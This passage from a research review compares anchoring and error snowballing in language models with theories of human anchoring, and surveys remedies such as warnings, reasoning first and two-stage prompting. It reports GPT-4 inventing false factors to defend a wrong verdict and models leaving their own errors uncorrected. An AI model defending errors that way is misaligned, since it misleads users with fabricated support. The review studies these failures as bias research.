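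Petrova and Vejsiu claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" removes it when κ, a measure of how much the word changes the internal state, exceeds

κ* = (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

These two claims are inconsistent. The theory predicts a blind spot only when ρ is 1 or more, but in that range the threshold κ* is zero or negative, and Petrova and Vejsiu call it vacuous. To explain the effect of "Wait", they use ρ = 0.95 and κ = 0.243, which is above the threshold of 0.026, but at ρ = 0.95 the theory predicts no blind spot for "Wait" to remove.

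The proof also leads to the opposite inequality. There, "Wait" changes ρ to ρ + κ(1 + ρ), which must stay below 1, so κ must be smaller than κ*. With the paper's numbers, "Wait" would raise ρ from 0.95 to about 1.42 and so create a blind spot.

The theory treats an external error as fixed text and an internal one as a disturbance that arises during generation, but Tsui inserted both as fixed text, so the experiment doesn't contain the difference the theory depends on. The paper also gives 64.5% as the blind-spot rate across four language models, but the individual rates it lists are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average about 36%. Tsui's account is incomplete, but this theory is not a credible replacement.

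### Seeing one's own first answer

A fairer comparison would invite the model to reconsider in both conditions. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They then asked again in a new prompt that either showed the model's first answer in its earlier turn or replaced it with "xx". In both versions, a user message told the model that it could change its answer.

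The same message described advice that the researchers had made up and attributed to another language model. The advice opposed the first answer, agreed with it or was hidden. The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as between 50% and 100%. The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on 2,000 questions.

Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer. With opposing advice, it changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview showed a similar drop under opposing advice, from 81.8% when the answer was hidden to 36.2% when it was visible. GPT-4o, however, changed its answer almost as often when it was visible (83.8%) as when it was hidden (87.9%).

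Some of this stability is sensible. The researchers sampled at temperature 1, so a model that cannot see its first answer will sometimes change it at random, and it has no reason to do so without new information. But seeing its own answer also raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points. (Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities of the two options, adjusted to match the model's actual accuracy.) This increase was unjustified, because the model's own answer gave it no new information about the city.

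### Overreaction to contrary advice

Bayes' rule shows how much opposing advice should matter. If the model's confidence in its answer is p and the adviser is right with probability a, its new confidence should be

p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a)

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy gives the opposite one, its confidence should fall to about 63%, and it should keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as it should have. A drop that large would take the model in this example to about 37%, and it would switch. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence only about 1.1 times as much as it should have. The ratio for opposing advice was 2.44 for GPT-4o and 3.40 for the larger Gemma 3 27B.

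The overreaction is clearest in the point at which Gemma started to keep its own answer. By Bayes' rule, a model should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence above which a model should keep its answer | Confidence above which Gemma usually kept it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

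The prompt listed the adviser's accuracy as 50%, which is no better than a coin toss on a question with two options. Gemma still usually followed the adviser unless its own confidence was above 77%.

The two biases push confidence in opposite directions. Under opposing advice, Gemma ended up about 30 points less confident than it should have been when its first answer was hidden, and about 9 points more confident when it was visible. Seeing its own answer brought it closer to the ideal because the unjustified boost counteracted the overreaction. These biases could also explain how a model can defend a claim within one response and then drop it when a user objects, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with its T-shirt prices. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the overreaction to opposing advice isn't ordinary sycophancy, which should also exaggerate the effect of supporting advice.

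### The same answer under another name

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was simply copying the visible answer. They gave it a trivial task, choosing the even number from a pair, and in some prompts replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own correct answer 8.8% of the time, so it was still using the question. The result also suggests that a model is much more likely to correct an error in its own turn when a new message invites it to reconsider, although Gemma 3 was not among the 14 models in Tsui's measurement of the average blind spot.

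In the most direct test of authorship, the only change was that the user's message attributed the visible answer to another language model of similar size. Gemma changed its answer 33.2% of the time when this answer was visible and 31.3% of the time when it was hidden, so seeing the answer no longer made Gemma less likely to change it. The researchers conclude that models stick to an answer only when it is their own.

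The prompt changes they describe affect only the user's message, so the answer apparently stayed in the model's own turn. If so, its position alone can't explain the original effect. The result is also hard to explain as a use of evidence. A second model independently giving the same answer is a reason for more confidence and rereading one's own answer is not, but Gemma responded the opposite way.

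But the new wording changed more than the stated author. It also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the original version gave no such warning about Gemma's own answer. The warning could have made the answer easier to discard, whoever had written it. Telling Gemma that its own accuracy was unknown would separate the two explanations. Until someone runs that control, the result is suggestive evidence, from one 12-billion-parameter model, that a label of authorship matters beyond position. Even if confirmed, the effect would show only sensitivity to the label, since the text is the same.

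### Does GPT-4o come to believe its own essays?

Psychologists have a much stronger notion of attachment to one's own claims. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel discomfort when their behaviour conflicts with their attitudes, and they often reduce the discomfort by changing their attitudes. Someone who agrees to write an essay supporting a policy they oppose tends to like the policy more afterwards, especially if they believe they chose freely to write the essay.

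In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tried this on GPT-4o. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. Then, in what they described as an unrelated task, they asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales, using its broad knowledge and not the essay. In the choice condition, they told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful. In the no-choice condition, they told it which one to write. The main study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, had 150 runs in each of six conditions.

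The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from the study's overall mean.

| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

GPT-4o's ratings followed its essays. The gap between the two sides was 1.76 without a choice and 2.32 with one, so about three quarters of the effect appeared without a choice. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that an effect without a choice is unusual in people, and that much of it may be a "context window effect", in which positive text makes further positive text more likely. They also report effects far larger than those typically seen in people. But they measure size relative to the spread of the ratings, and repeated runs of one model on the same prompt probably vary less than different people do.

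Their case for something like a human self rests on the remaining quarter. They argue that an effect of the context window would be the same whether or not the model had a choice. They also had Claude 3.5 rate the essays and found that differences in quality did not explain the effect of choice.

Contrary to the argument, ordinary text prediction could produce a real choice effect. The two conditions use different prompts, which imply different things about the writer. People who volunteer to praise a politician usually like him more than people who are ordered to. A model that has learned this from human writing should predict warmer ratings after a voluntary essay, whether or not it represents itself as an agent with attitudes.

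GPT-4o never sees the same essay presented as somebody else's work in the study. A researcher could put each essay in a user's message, say that another person had chosen or been told to write it, and ask GPT-4o for its rating. If the ratings moved just as far, the shift would come from reading the essay. A larger shift after its own essays would suggest that authorship matters, but the conversational role would also differ, as it does in Tsui's test.

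## Is this human anchoring, autoregressive commitment, or something else?

Psychologists still disagree about what causes anchoring in people. All the main theories can explain the wheel of fortune result, so a similar result in a language model does not show which theory, if any, applies to the model.

### Theories of human anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. Epley and Gilovich (2006) added an explanation of why they stop early. As *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) summarises it, people consider values further and further from the anchor until they reach one that seems plausible enough. Suppose someone thinks a city could have anywhere from 800 to 1,600 bridges. They would stop near 800 if they started from 500 and near 1,600 if they started from 2,500, which gives an anchoring index of 0.4.

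This theory predicts more anchoring when people are less able to put effort into adjusting. In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) review evidence that time pressure, alcohol and a demanding second task all reduce adjustment. Paying people for accuracy should increase adjustment, and it did when they had come up with the anchor themselves, for example by starting from 100°C to estimate the boiling point of water on Mount Everest. When the experimenter supplied the anchor, payment usually made no difference.

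That failure led some psychologists to look for another mechanism behind supplied anchors. Strack and Mussweiler (1997) proposed selective accessibility. When asked whether the Eiffel Tower is taller or shorter than 800 metres, people consider whether it might be 800 metres tall, which brings to mind facts that suggest a great height. Those facts are still easy to recall when people estimate the height. The theory predicts that an anchor's effect will last as long as these facts remain accessible, even if people see other numbers in the meantime.

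The evidence from payments now looks less decisive. According to Lieder and colleagues' review, Simmons and colleagues found in 2010 that wanting to be accurate also makes people adjust more from supplied anchors, as long as they know which direction to adjust.

Numerical priming is a simpler theory, which psychologists associate with experiments by Wilson and colleagues. It holds that a recently seen number stays in mind and influences the next numerical answer, whatever the number referred to. It predicts that an anchor of 7,300 metres will have a different effect from the equal length of 7.3 kilometres, and Wong and Kwong reported such a difference in 2000. However, Lieder and colleagues note, citing Brewer and Chapman's 2002 paper *The Fragile Basic Anchoring Effect*, that incidental anchors have a smaller effect than comparison anchors and that their effect depends on details of the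 number and its presentation. Much of the research on what happens inside language models uses slot-machine sentences, so it studies the kind of anchoring that is less reliable in people.

Frederick and Mochon (2012) argued that an anchor changes how people use the response scale. After someone thinks about a raccoon's weight, 500 kilograms seems heavier, so they give a lower estimate of a giraffe's weight even though their idea of the giraffe has not changed. This theory, called scale distortion, predicts that a new number on the same scale will override the earlier one.

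Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested this prediction on 512 people. They first compared the size of 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower and a football field, with random numbers of metres from a simulated slot machine. They estimated the sizes after all 13 comparisons, in the same order, so twelve other questions about metres came between each comparison and its estimate.

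The original anchors still had a strong effect. Estimates differed by about 234 metres between the lowest anchor, 1, and the highest, 1,000, an index of about 0.23. The anchor for the previous object had no significant effect (about 18 metres over the same range), and the previous estimate had at most a small effect. These results are evidence against scale distortion as the main cause of anchoring in this task, and against a simple form of numerical priming in which the most recent number should matter most. Selective accessibility fits better, because each anchor affected the object that people had compared with it. Bahník acknowledges that people could instead have formed an estimate during the comparison and remembered it.

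The last major theory treats anchoring as a rational use of limited time. In Lieder and colleagues' model, a person repeatedly considers a small change to the current estimate and is more likely to accept it if the new value is more probable than the old one. With enough changes, the anchor would no longer matter, but each change takes time. The best number of changes minimises

total cost = (cost per change × number of changes) + expected error

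In a simplified example, a person starts from an anchor 100 units from the truth, and each change they make removes a fifth of the remaining error. If the time a change takes matters as much to them as 3 units of error, they do best to make nine changes and accept an error of about 13. If it matters as much as 10 units, they do best to stop after four, with an error of about 41. They are more anchored in the second case but are still making the best use of their time.

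Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues show that their model can account for ten known findings about anchoring, but a flexible model can often be fitted to known results. The model's new prediction is that people will adjust less when time is costly and more when errors are costly, whether they or the experimenter supplied the anchor. They confirmed this in two experiments that varied the two costs independently.

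### Commitment cannot explain the first token

Autoregressive commitment has no counterpart among these theories, because it concerns a model's own output. It can affect only the later factors in the probability of a response, since the first, P(y₁ | x), depends only on the prompt. If commitment were the whole explanation of anchoring, adding an anchor to the prompt would leave this factor unchanged:

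P(y₁ | prompt with anchor) = P(y₁ | prompt without anchor)

Owusu and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment contradicts this. The answer was a single letter, and they measured its probability before the model generated anything. They averaged the results over 20 random orders of the options, so a preference for a particular letter or position is unlikely to explain the effect.

The table shows how far the average answer moved, as a percentage of the options' range. The last column adds the two shifts. This sum is comparable to an anchoring index calculated from means, because the options usually run from the low anchor to the high one.

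| Model | Low anchor | High anchor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | −3.5% | +4.2% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −6.3% | +2.3% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | −11.2% | +13.4% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −14.1% | +20.2% | 34.3% |

Some of this may be text matching, because the anchor also appears among the options. But text matching isn't autoregressive commitment either, because it also happens before the model has answered.

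This argument is limited for reasoning models because they write a trace before answering, so the first token of the answer is far from the first token generated. Suppose a model begins its trace by writing that 2,500 fjords seems high and 1,800 is more likely. The prompt anchor may have influenced the figure of 1,800, and commitment could then preserve that figure through the rest of the trace. Commitment can therefore prolong or strengthen anchoring in a reasoning model, but cannot start it.

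Snowballing, by contrast, requires earlier output by definition, so commitment could cause it, but the evidence for this is mixed. Changing earlier letters in the DNA task changed the accuracy of later ones, but imitation could explain that. In the SimpleQA experiment, later errors were about as common after a correct replacement as after a false one.

### When the model first answers "higher" or "lower"

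Comparison anchors are an intermediate case if the model answers the comparison question before it gives an estimate. A reply of "Higher" or "Lower" only rules out estimates on one side of the anchor. It doesn't commit the model to a nearby estimate, and it can push estimates away from the anchor.

Suppose a model without an anchor is equally likely to give any number of fjords from 0 to 3,000, so its median estimate is 1,500. When asked whether the number is higher or lower than 500, it gives the more probable answer, "Higher". If it then sticks to that answer and is otherwise unaffected by the anchor, its estimates will lie between 500 and 3,000, with a median of 1,750. With an anchor of 2,500, it answers "Lower", and the median is 1,250. The index is (1,250 − 1,750) / (2,500 − 500) = −0.25, which is negative because the low anchor produced the higher estimates.

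If the model instead samples its reply according to the probability it assigns to each answer, it will sometimes answer "Lower" when the anchor is 500, then give an estimate below 500. Over many runs, its estimates will again be spread evenly from 0 to 3,000, and the index will be 0. Commitment to the reply can produce ordinary anchoring only if the replies are distorted, for example if the model answers "Higher" to an anchor of 2,500 more often than its unanchored estimates would justify.

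This makes the sign of the index informative. The SynAnchors averages ignore the sign, but Huang and colleagues mention negative values on only a few questions. This suggests that most shifts were toward the anchor and that commitment to the reply was not the main cause. In their causal tracing, the reply had little effect, which is consistent with this.

*Anchors in the Machine* shows that an anchor can shift a model's estimate even if the model never answers the comparison question. Its prompts ask whether a percentage is larger or smaller than the anchor, then immediately ask for an estimate. To measure how much answering the comparison question adds to the effect, researchers would need to test the same model on the same questions with and without that answer.

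### What the model has learned about nearby text

Commitment to earlier output cannot be the common cause of anchoring and snowballing, because anchoring can occur without any earlier output. A common cause would have to apply to text in both the prompt and the response. One candidate is training, which rewards a model for using whatever earlier text helps to predict the next token. Writers rarely mention a number for no reason, and a claim made early in a text usually agrees with what comes later. A model could therefore learn to give some weight to nearby numbers and earlier claims even when they are irrelevant or false.

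For a number in the prompt, a simple version of this account is

estimate = w × (answer if the number is relevant) + (1 − w) × (answer if it is not)

where w is the probability that the number is relevant. Suppose a model that would otherwise say Gandhi died at 78 gives the slot-machine number a 10% chance of being the answer. Its average estimate is 0.1 × 64 + 0.9 × 78 = 76.6 with the low anchor and 78.1 with the high anchor of 79. The index is 1.5/15 = 0.1, the same as w. A value of 0.1 might be reasonable across all the text that the model has learned to predict, but it is too high for a number from a slot machine.

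The same account can explain why a model gives false factors. Text that calls a number composite often goes on to give its factors, so once GPT-4 wrongly calls 9677 composite, the most likely continuation is a factorisation, whether or not a correct one exists.

Lieder and colleagues make a similar point about people, who can reasonably treat a comparison question as a clue to the answer.

This account also improves on the idea that models inherit anchoring from biased human writers. A model can learn a relation between an anchor and an estimate only if both appear in the text. Someone who sees a number on a slot machine and then overestimates Gandhi's age usually won't write down that number. Listing prices and earlier forecasts do appear beside the estimates they influence, but they are often useful evidence. A model can mostly learn from such text that nearby numbers tend to be informative,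 and it may then apply this too widely.

Several earlier results fit this explanation. For example, gpt-oss-120B relied on anchors only for invented quantities, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more weight to credible sources and plausible prices.

Other results are harder to explain. GPT-5.4 Mini's average price overshot a suggestion of $58, and GPT 5.2 moved away from a label of VULNERABLE. A model that simply averaged the suggestion with its own answer would do neither.

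The main weakness of this account is that its supporters could attribute each exception to some other pattern in the training text. If the only evidence that a model has learned to treat nearby numbers as informative is that it shifts toward them, the explanation is circular. Researchers could avoid this by first counting how often different kinds of number are relevant to a later answer in a public training corpus. Page numbers are rarely related to the quantities discussed on the page, whereas earlier estimates often are. If both shifted a model's answers equally, that would be strong evidence against the account. Equal, nonzero shifts toward random and reliable numbers in Jhang's experiment would also count against it.

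This account and commitment can make opposite predictions about earlier claims in a response. Suppose the response contains a wrong answer followed by a note that a random-number generator chose it. A model that keeps to claims merely because they are part of its response should still defend the answer, while a model that has learned how informative different claims are should discard it.

### People and models compared

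The table compares findings on people with findings on models. Most of the findings on anchoring in people come from Lieder and colleagues' review.

| Feature | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size | Index of 0.36 for the wheel of fortune and about 0.23 for the slot machine and 13 objects; other studies report 0.4 to 0.6 | About 0.13 in six small, older models; mean absolute index of 0.28 to 0.62 on SynAnchors; from 0 to about 1 in gpt-oss-120B, depending on the question |
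| Incidental anchors | Smaller effect than comparison anchors, and sensitive to presentation | Little effect on the strongest models in SynAnchors; total shifts of 8% to 34% of the answer range in four open models |
| Confidence | Uncertain people shift more; experts usually shift less | Uncertain models shift more, though the measure may exaggerate this |
| Direction | Toward both low and high anchors | Usually toward the anchor; GPT-3 and GPT 5.2 moved away in some tests |
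| Graded or threshold response | The shift grows with the anchor's distance, but more slowly once the anchor is implausible | Claude Haiku 4.5's shift grew with moderate price suggestions and almost vanished at $1,000; GPT-4.1's grades for one text showed a threshold-like response |
| Effect of warnings | Warnings usually fail to reduce the effect of supplied anchors | A request to think carefully did not reduce the share of anchored questions in two models |
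| Defence of earlier claims | People who write an essay against their own view often move toward it, especially after a free choice | GPT-4 invented factors to support wrong verdicts, and many models leave errors in their own responses uncorrected; Claude Haiku 4.5 usually gave up its price after one challenge |

The effect sizes for humans and models overlap, but they measure different kinds of variation. In most human experiments, each person answers a question once, so the median comes from people with different knowledge. A model's median comes from repeated samples of one system or from its probabilities. A model that always gives the same answer can have an index of 0 or 1 on a single question, which is less likely for a group of people who disagree. Averaging over many questions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

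The rows on warnings describe different kinds of warning. Wilson and colleagues warned people about the anchoring effect itself, while Huang and colleagues told the models to interpret the question carefully and think cautiously, without mentioning the anchor. With that instruction, the share of anchored questions rose from 34.7% to 36.8% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 40.0% to 43.0% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These small changes don't show how the models would respond to a specific warning. In Bose's test, telling gpt-oss-120B that it was taking part in a study of anchoring made no important difference. This is closer to the human result, but it covers only one model.

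Claude and people may respond differently to implausible anchors. A 1994 study by Chapman and Johnson found that raising an already unrealistic anchor increases its effect on people less than raising a realistic one does, whereas Claude's shift became smaller with implausible anchors. But Claude's anchors were prices suggested by a colleague or some other source, and people might also ignore an intern's suggestion to charge $1,000 for a T-shirt. A fair comparison would give people and models the same anchors in the same wording.

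The evidence on earlier claims is the least comparable between humans and models. Writing an essay can change a person's attitude even after they have finished it. GPT-4 offered false factors to support an answer it had already given in the same response, but rejected most of them in a new session. This looks more like dependence on the current text than a lasting change in belief.

### Does similar behaviour imply a similar process?

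The best argument for a shared process is that people and models respond to some of the same conditions. Both shift more toward an anchor when they are uncertain, and comparison anchors usually affect both more than incidental ones do. Owusu and Feldman note that uncertainty increases anchoring in people, and suggest that anchoring in models may reflect a trade-off between uncertainty and computation, as in Lieder and colleagues' theory.

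These similarities are evidence that models don't just copy any number in the prompt. They are weaker evidence that people and models share a process, because many different systems would behave this way. A short program that averages its own estimate with the anchor, weighting each by its reliability, would also shift more when its own estimate was uncertain. It would give comparison anchors more weight too, if it treated them as more relevant. People and models may resemble each other because both have to estimate an unknown quantity from limited information.

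In Lieder and colleagues' theory, people decide how many adjustments to make, and they make fewer when they have more reason to answer quickly. This is hard to compare with a model that answers directly, which passes every token through the same number of layers however serious an error would be. A reasoning model can vary the length of its trace, so it provides a better test. The theory would predict a larger shift toward the anchor when the model has a reason to finish quickly, and a smaller one when errors are more serious.

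Huang and colleagues draw a different parallel, comparing the early-layer effects in their causal tracing to selective accessibility, the automatic recall of anchor-consistent information in people. They call the analogy partial, and the tracing does not show that the model retrieved facts consistent with the anchor. A more direct test would be to ask a model whether a pelican weighs more than 100 kilograms, then have it describe a pelican. It would support selective accessibility if the model mentioned features that suggest a heavy bird more often after this question than after one with an anchor of 1 kilogram.

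They also compare direct answers with the fast, intuitive judgement that Kahneman called System 1, and reasoning with the slower System 2. The comparison is a useful description of behaviour, since the reasoning models had the lowest rates of anchoring on SynAnchors. However, the same next-token process produces both reasoning traces and direct answers, so a reasoning trace is not evidence of a second system.

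*Anchors in the Machine*, however, argues that similar behaviour in people and models is not evidence of equivalent processes. Research on human anchoring supports this, because several theories can still explain the wheel-of-fortune result after half a century of experiments. Finding the same result in a model therefore cannot show which theory applies. If similar behaviour does not identify the process even among humans, it is even less likely to show that a person and a neural network share one.

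Differences between models support the same conclusion. In Owusu and colleagues' experiment, Llama and Qwen both moved toward the anchors, but the layers mainly responsible were at different depths. This is not conclusive, because two networks could perform the same computation in different layers. It does show that little can be inferred about what happens inside a model from the size and direction of a shift.

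Behaviour is informative about process when two theories predict different results. The first-token result is behavioural, since it uses only output probabilities, yet it rules out commitment as the origin of anchoring in direct answers. Bahník's experiment also used only people's answers, and it created a serious problem for scale distortion.

Repeating Bahník's experiment on a model would show whether each estimate follows its own anchor or the most recent number. But even if the model's answers matched the human pattern, the cause could be different. People had to remember something across twelve other questions, which is why the delay was informative. A model can use attention to reread the exact sentence about the Eiffel Tower and its anchor, which is still in its context.

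## What reduces anchoring and snowballing?

The surest way to prevent anchoring is to leave the anchoring number out of the prompt, because it can shift even the first token of an answer. Snowballing needs other remedies because the model makes the early error itself. Researchers have tried changing the context, instructions, reasoning, training and the way software picks each token.

Huang and colleagues ran the widest set of trials, testing six remedies on SynAnchors with two small models from 2024. The table gives the percentage of questions that met their criteria for anchoring. Contrastive decoding has two rows because they tried it with two ranges of layers.

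| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B, comparison | Llama-3.1-8B, incidental | Llama-3.1-8B, all | Qwen2.5-7B, comparison | Qwen2.5-7B, incidental | Qwen2.5-7B, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Request for caution | 38.3% | 34.3% | 36.8% | 46.7% | 37.5% | 43.0% |
| Background knowledge | 43.3% | 62.2% | 50.5% | 38.3% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| Second attempt | 36.7% | 41.0% | 38.4% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 48.0% |
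| Fine-tuning | 38.3% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 43.3% | 27.5% | 37.0% |
| Contrastive decoding, low layers | 36.7% | 38.9% | 37.5% | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Contrastive decoding, high layers | 38.3% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Two-stage reasoning | 19.0% | 33.3% | 24.7% | 34.5% | 50.0% | 40.8% |

Two-stage reasoning lowered Llama's total by ten percentage points. No other remedy lowered either model's total by more than three points, or about three questions.

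### Changing the context

Kapetanovic and colleagues describe leaving out irrelevant metadata as the direct safeguard for automated grading. Of the 219 messages that the old classifier had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1 labelled 76.3% correctly when their plain prompt gave it only the message and 68.5% when the prompt also contained a wrong label. Leaving out the earlier label also shortens the prompt, and a company can still keep the label in its records. But the model then has less information, which matters if the earlier judgement is usually right.

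A system can also take a model's own errors out of the context by checking each claim in a new session, as Zhang and colleagues did with GPT-4. This takes at least one extra call per claim and may reject some true claims.

Adding information is less reliable. For a question about how many pieces of plastic packaging UK homes throw away each year, Huang and colleagues added the fact that the UK has about 27.8 million households. Such facts raised Llama's share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 50.5% and left Qwen's unchanged at 40.0%. To use the household figure, a model has to estimate the number of pieces per household and multiply, but the instructions asked for a number with no working. The extra estimate may have made the answers more variable, which raises the relative error on incidental questions even if the anchor has no effect. Llama's result got worse mainly on those questions.

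Another approach is to add a second anchor that pulls the answer in the opposite direction. Lou and Sun (2024), in the preprint of *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, took questions from an online prediction game and used other players' predictions as anchors. On one question, GPT-4 answered 68 without a prediction, about 61 or 76 after seeing one, and 68.5 after seeing both. Showing both predictions worked on the eight questions where they fell on either side of the model's original answer. On the other four, the answer rose with either prediction alone and with both together. One answer rose from 16 to 19.5 or 22.8 with a single prediction, and to 22 with both.

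A model that averaged the predictions would produce the same pattern, so the second anchor probably offsets the first without making the model less susceptible to anchoring. Someone who doesn't know the original answer can't tell whether two anchors will cancel out. The original answers may themselves be anchored, because the control prompts also contained a number. The answer of 68 matches a published example about the temperature in Ottawa, where the prompt included the previous Sunday's temperature of 68°F.

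### Warnings and other instructions

If the number has to stay in the prompt, the simplest remedy is to tell the model to disregard it. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested such a warning on GPT-4.1 as it graded one summary. They also tested a step-by-step prompt that told the model to assess each criterion separately, with evidence, before giving a score. For each version, they made 100 calls without a prior score and 100 with each of four prior scores between 1.0 and 3.9.

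| Prompt | Mean grade, no prior score | Mean grade, prior score | Change | Change per point of prior score | Tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | +0.267 | 515 |
| Step by step | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | +0.506 | 606 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 | 546 |

The step-by-step prompt increased the total effect by 48% and used 18% more tokens, while the warning increased it by 7% and used 6% more. The step-by-step prompt increased the effect because it raised the grades given without a prior score, while those given with a prior score hardly changed. The model's grades also followed the value of the prior score more closely.

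Whether the warning failed depends on how anchoring is defined. With the warning, GPT-4.1 gave about the same grade whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, so an anchoring index would be close to 0. But adding the prior score and the revision note still lowered the grade by almost half a point, possibly because the model marks down any text that has already failed.

The warning also raised grades when there was no prior score to ignore, so using the standard prompt as the baseline understates the remaining anchoring effect. The mean grade with both the warning and a prior score is 4.043, only 0.2 below the standard prompt's 4.245, which makes it look as if the warning halved the effect.

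The warning did help on the commercial messages. Kapetanovic and colleagues report the results for these messages in two groups, according to whether the old classifier had been right. The table combines the groups and shows how many of the 441 messages GPT-4.1 labelled correctly.

| Prompt | No earlier label | Wrong earlier label | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 215 (48.8%) | 175 (39.7%) | 9.1 |
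| Step by step | 231 (52.4%) | 187 (42.4%) | 10.0 |
| Warning | 229 (51.9%) | 213 (48.3%) | 3.6 |

The warning removed more than half of the loss, while the step-by-step prompt made the model slightly more accurate overall but no more resistant to wrong labels. Every label in this test was wrong, so ignoring all of them was the best policy. If some labels were right, a warning would also lead the model to ignore some useful evidence.

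Lou and Sun had less success with an instruction to ignore the prediction. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the 12 questions with players' predictions. For two predictions 16 degrees apart, GPT-4o's average answers differed by 15.3 degrees without the instruction and 15.6 with it. On another question, the instruction cut the gap between GPT-4o's answers from 575 to 268, but it didn't help consistently across the 12 questions. Prompts that asked the models to reason step by step, state general principles first or reflect on their answers didn't help consistently either. The instruction to ignore the prediction also described the prediction as an expert's, which may have made the prediction more persuasive.

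### Reasoning before the answer

Step-by-step prompts appear to work much better against snowballing. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their questions about primes, senators and flights, GPT-4's error rate fell from 83.4% to 3.9% and ChatGPT's from 60.1% to 9.4%. Both models answered every senator question correctly.

When GPT-4 reasoned first, it still answered 58 of the 1,500 questions wrong, 21 about flights and 37 about primes. In 55 of those responses, about 95%, it made a false claim that it rejected in a separate session. But reasoning first prevented most of the initial errors, so responses with such a claim fell from 72% of all questions to under 4%.

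In one of ChatGPT's responses, this happened before the model reached a verdict. While tracing a route, it wrote that there were three flights from city E, although the list contained only two. It then named three destinations, including city C, and continued the route through C. In a separate session, it recognised that there was no flight from E to C. The word "three" had the same effect as a wrong "Yes" at the start of a response, because the model then had to name a third flight to be consistent with it.

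Reasoning first delays commitment to an answer but introduces smaller commitments along the way. If x is the prompt, r the reasoning and a the answer, then

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

where the sum runs over all the chains of reasoning that the model might write. The answer can now draw on the results in r, but each step of r depends on the steps before it. Suppose a chain has ten steps, each with a 2% chance of an error that would ruin the answer. If the model never recovers, it will be wrong 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If it repairs half of these errors, it will be wrong about 10% of the time. Fewer errors and better recovery both help, and a step-by-step prompt guarantees neither.

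The two-stage reasoning in SynAnchors targets the anchor more directly. Huang and colleagues told the model to set its own criteria before accepting any reference value and to consider how it would judge the question without one. The model had up to 128 tokens for this reasoning, and a final prompt then asked for a more accurate answer. The number of anchored comparison questions fell from 23 of 60 to 11 of 58 in Llama and from 26 of 60 to 20 of 58 in Qwen. Asking the models to rethink their answer without the criteria barely helped Llama and made Qwen worse, so an extra chance to answer can't explain the drop.

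On incidental questions, the same method raised the count from 11 of 38 to 13 of 39 in Llama and from 14 to 20 of 40 in Qwen. The increase in Qwen cancelled out its improvement. The instruction refers to a "reference value", which fits a comparison anchor but not the number of notifications on a phone, so the wording may have led the model to treat an irrelevant number as a reference. More variable answers could also explain some of the increase.

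### When the reasoning starts badly

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested how well reasoning models recover from a poor start to their traces. The models were QwQ-32B and smaller Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers took ten wrong responses from each model, each to a different problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They kept the first 15% of each response and had the model continue from there 16 separate times.

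When models continued from the openings of responses that later failed, their accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when they started the same problems afresh. The difficulty of the problems cannot explain the drop, since they were the same in both cases. But the openings did not necessarily contain a false statement, and could also have done harm by choosing an unpromising method. The result is therefore evidence that early text constrains later reasoning, but not that models defend early errors.

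*The First Few Tokens Are All You Need* (2025) found that openings usually matter less. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-Math-7B-Instruct, different attempts at a problem tended to begin similarly, and errors mostly occurred later. The researchers located the errors by resampling the rest of the solution 32 times from each token of a correct attempt and an incorrect one. The two findings are compatible because a typical opening may be harmless even if a bad one lowers accuracy, and because 15% of a long reasoning trace covers far more than the first few tokens.

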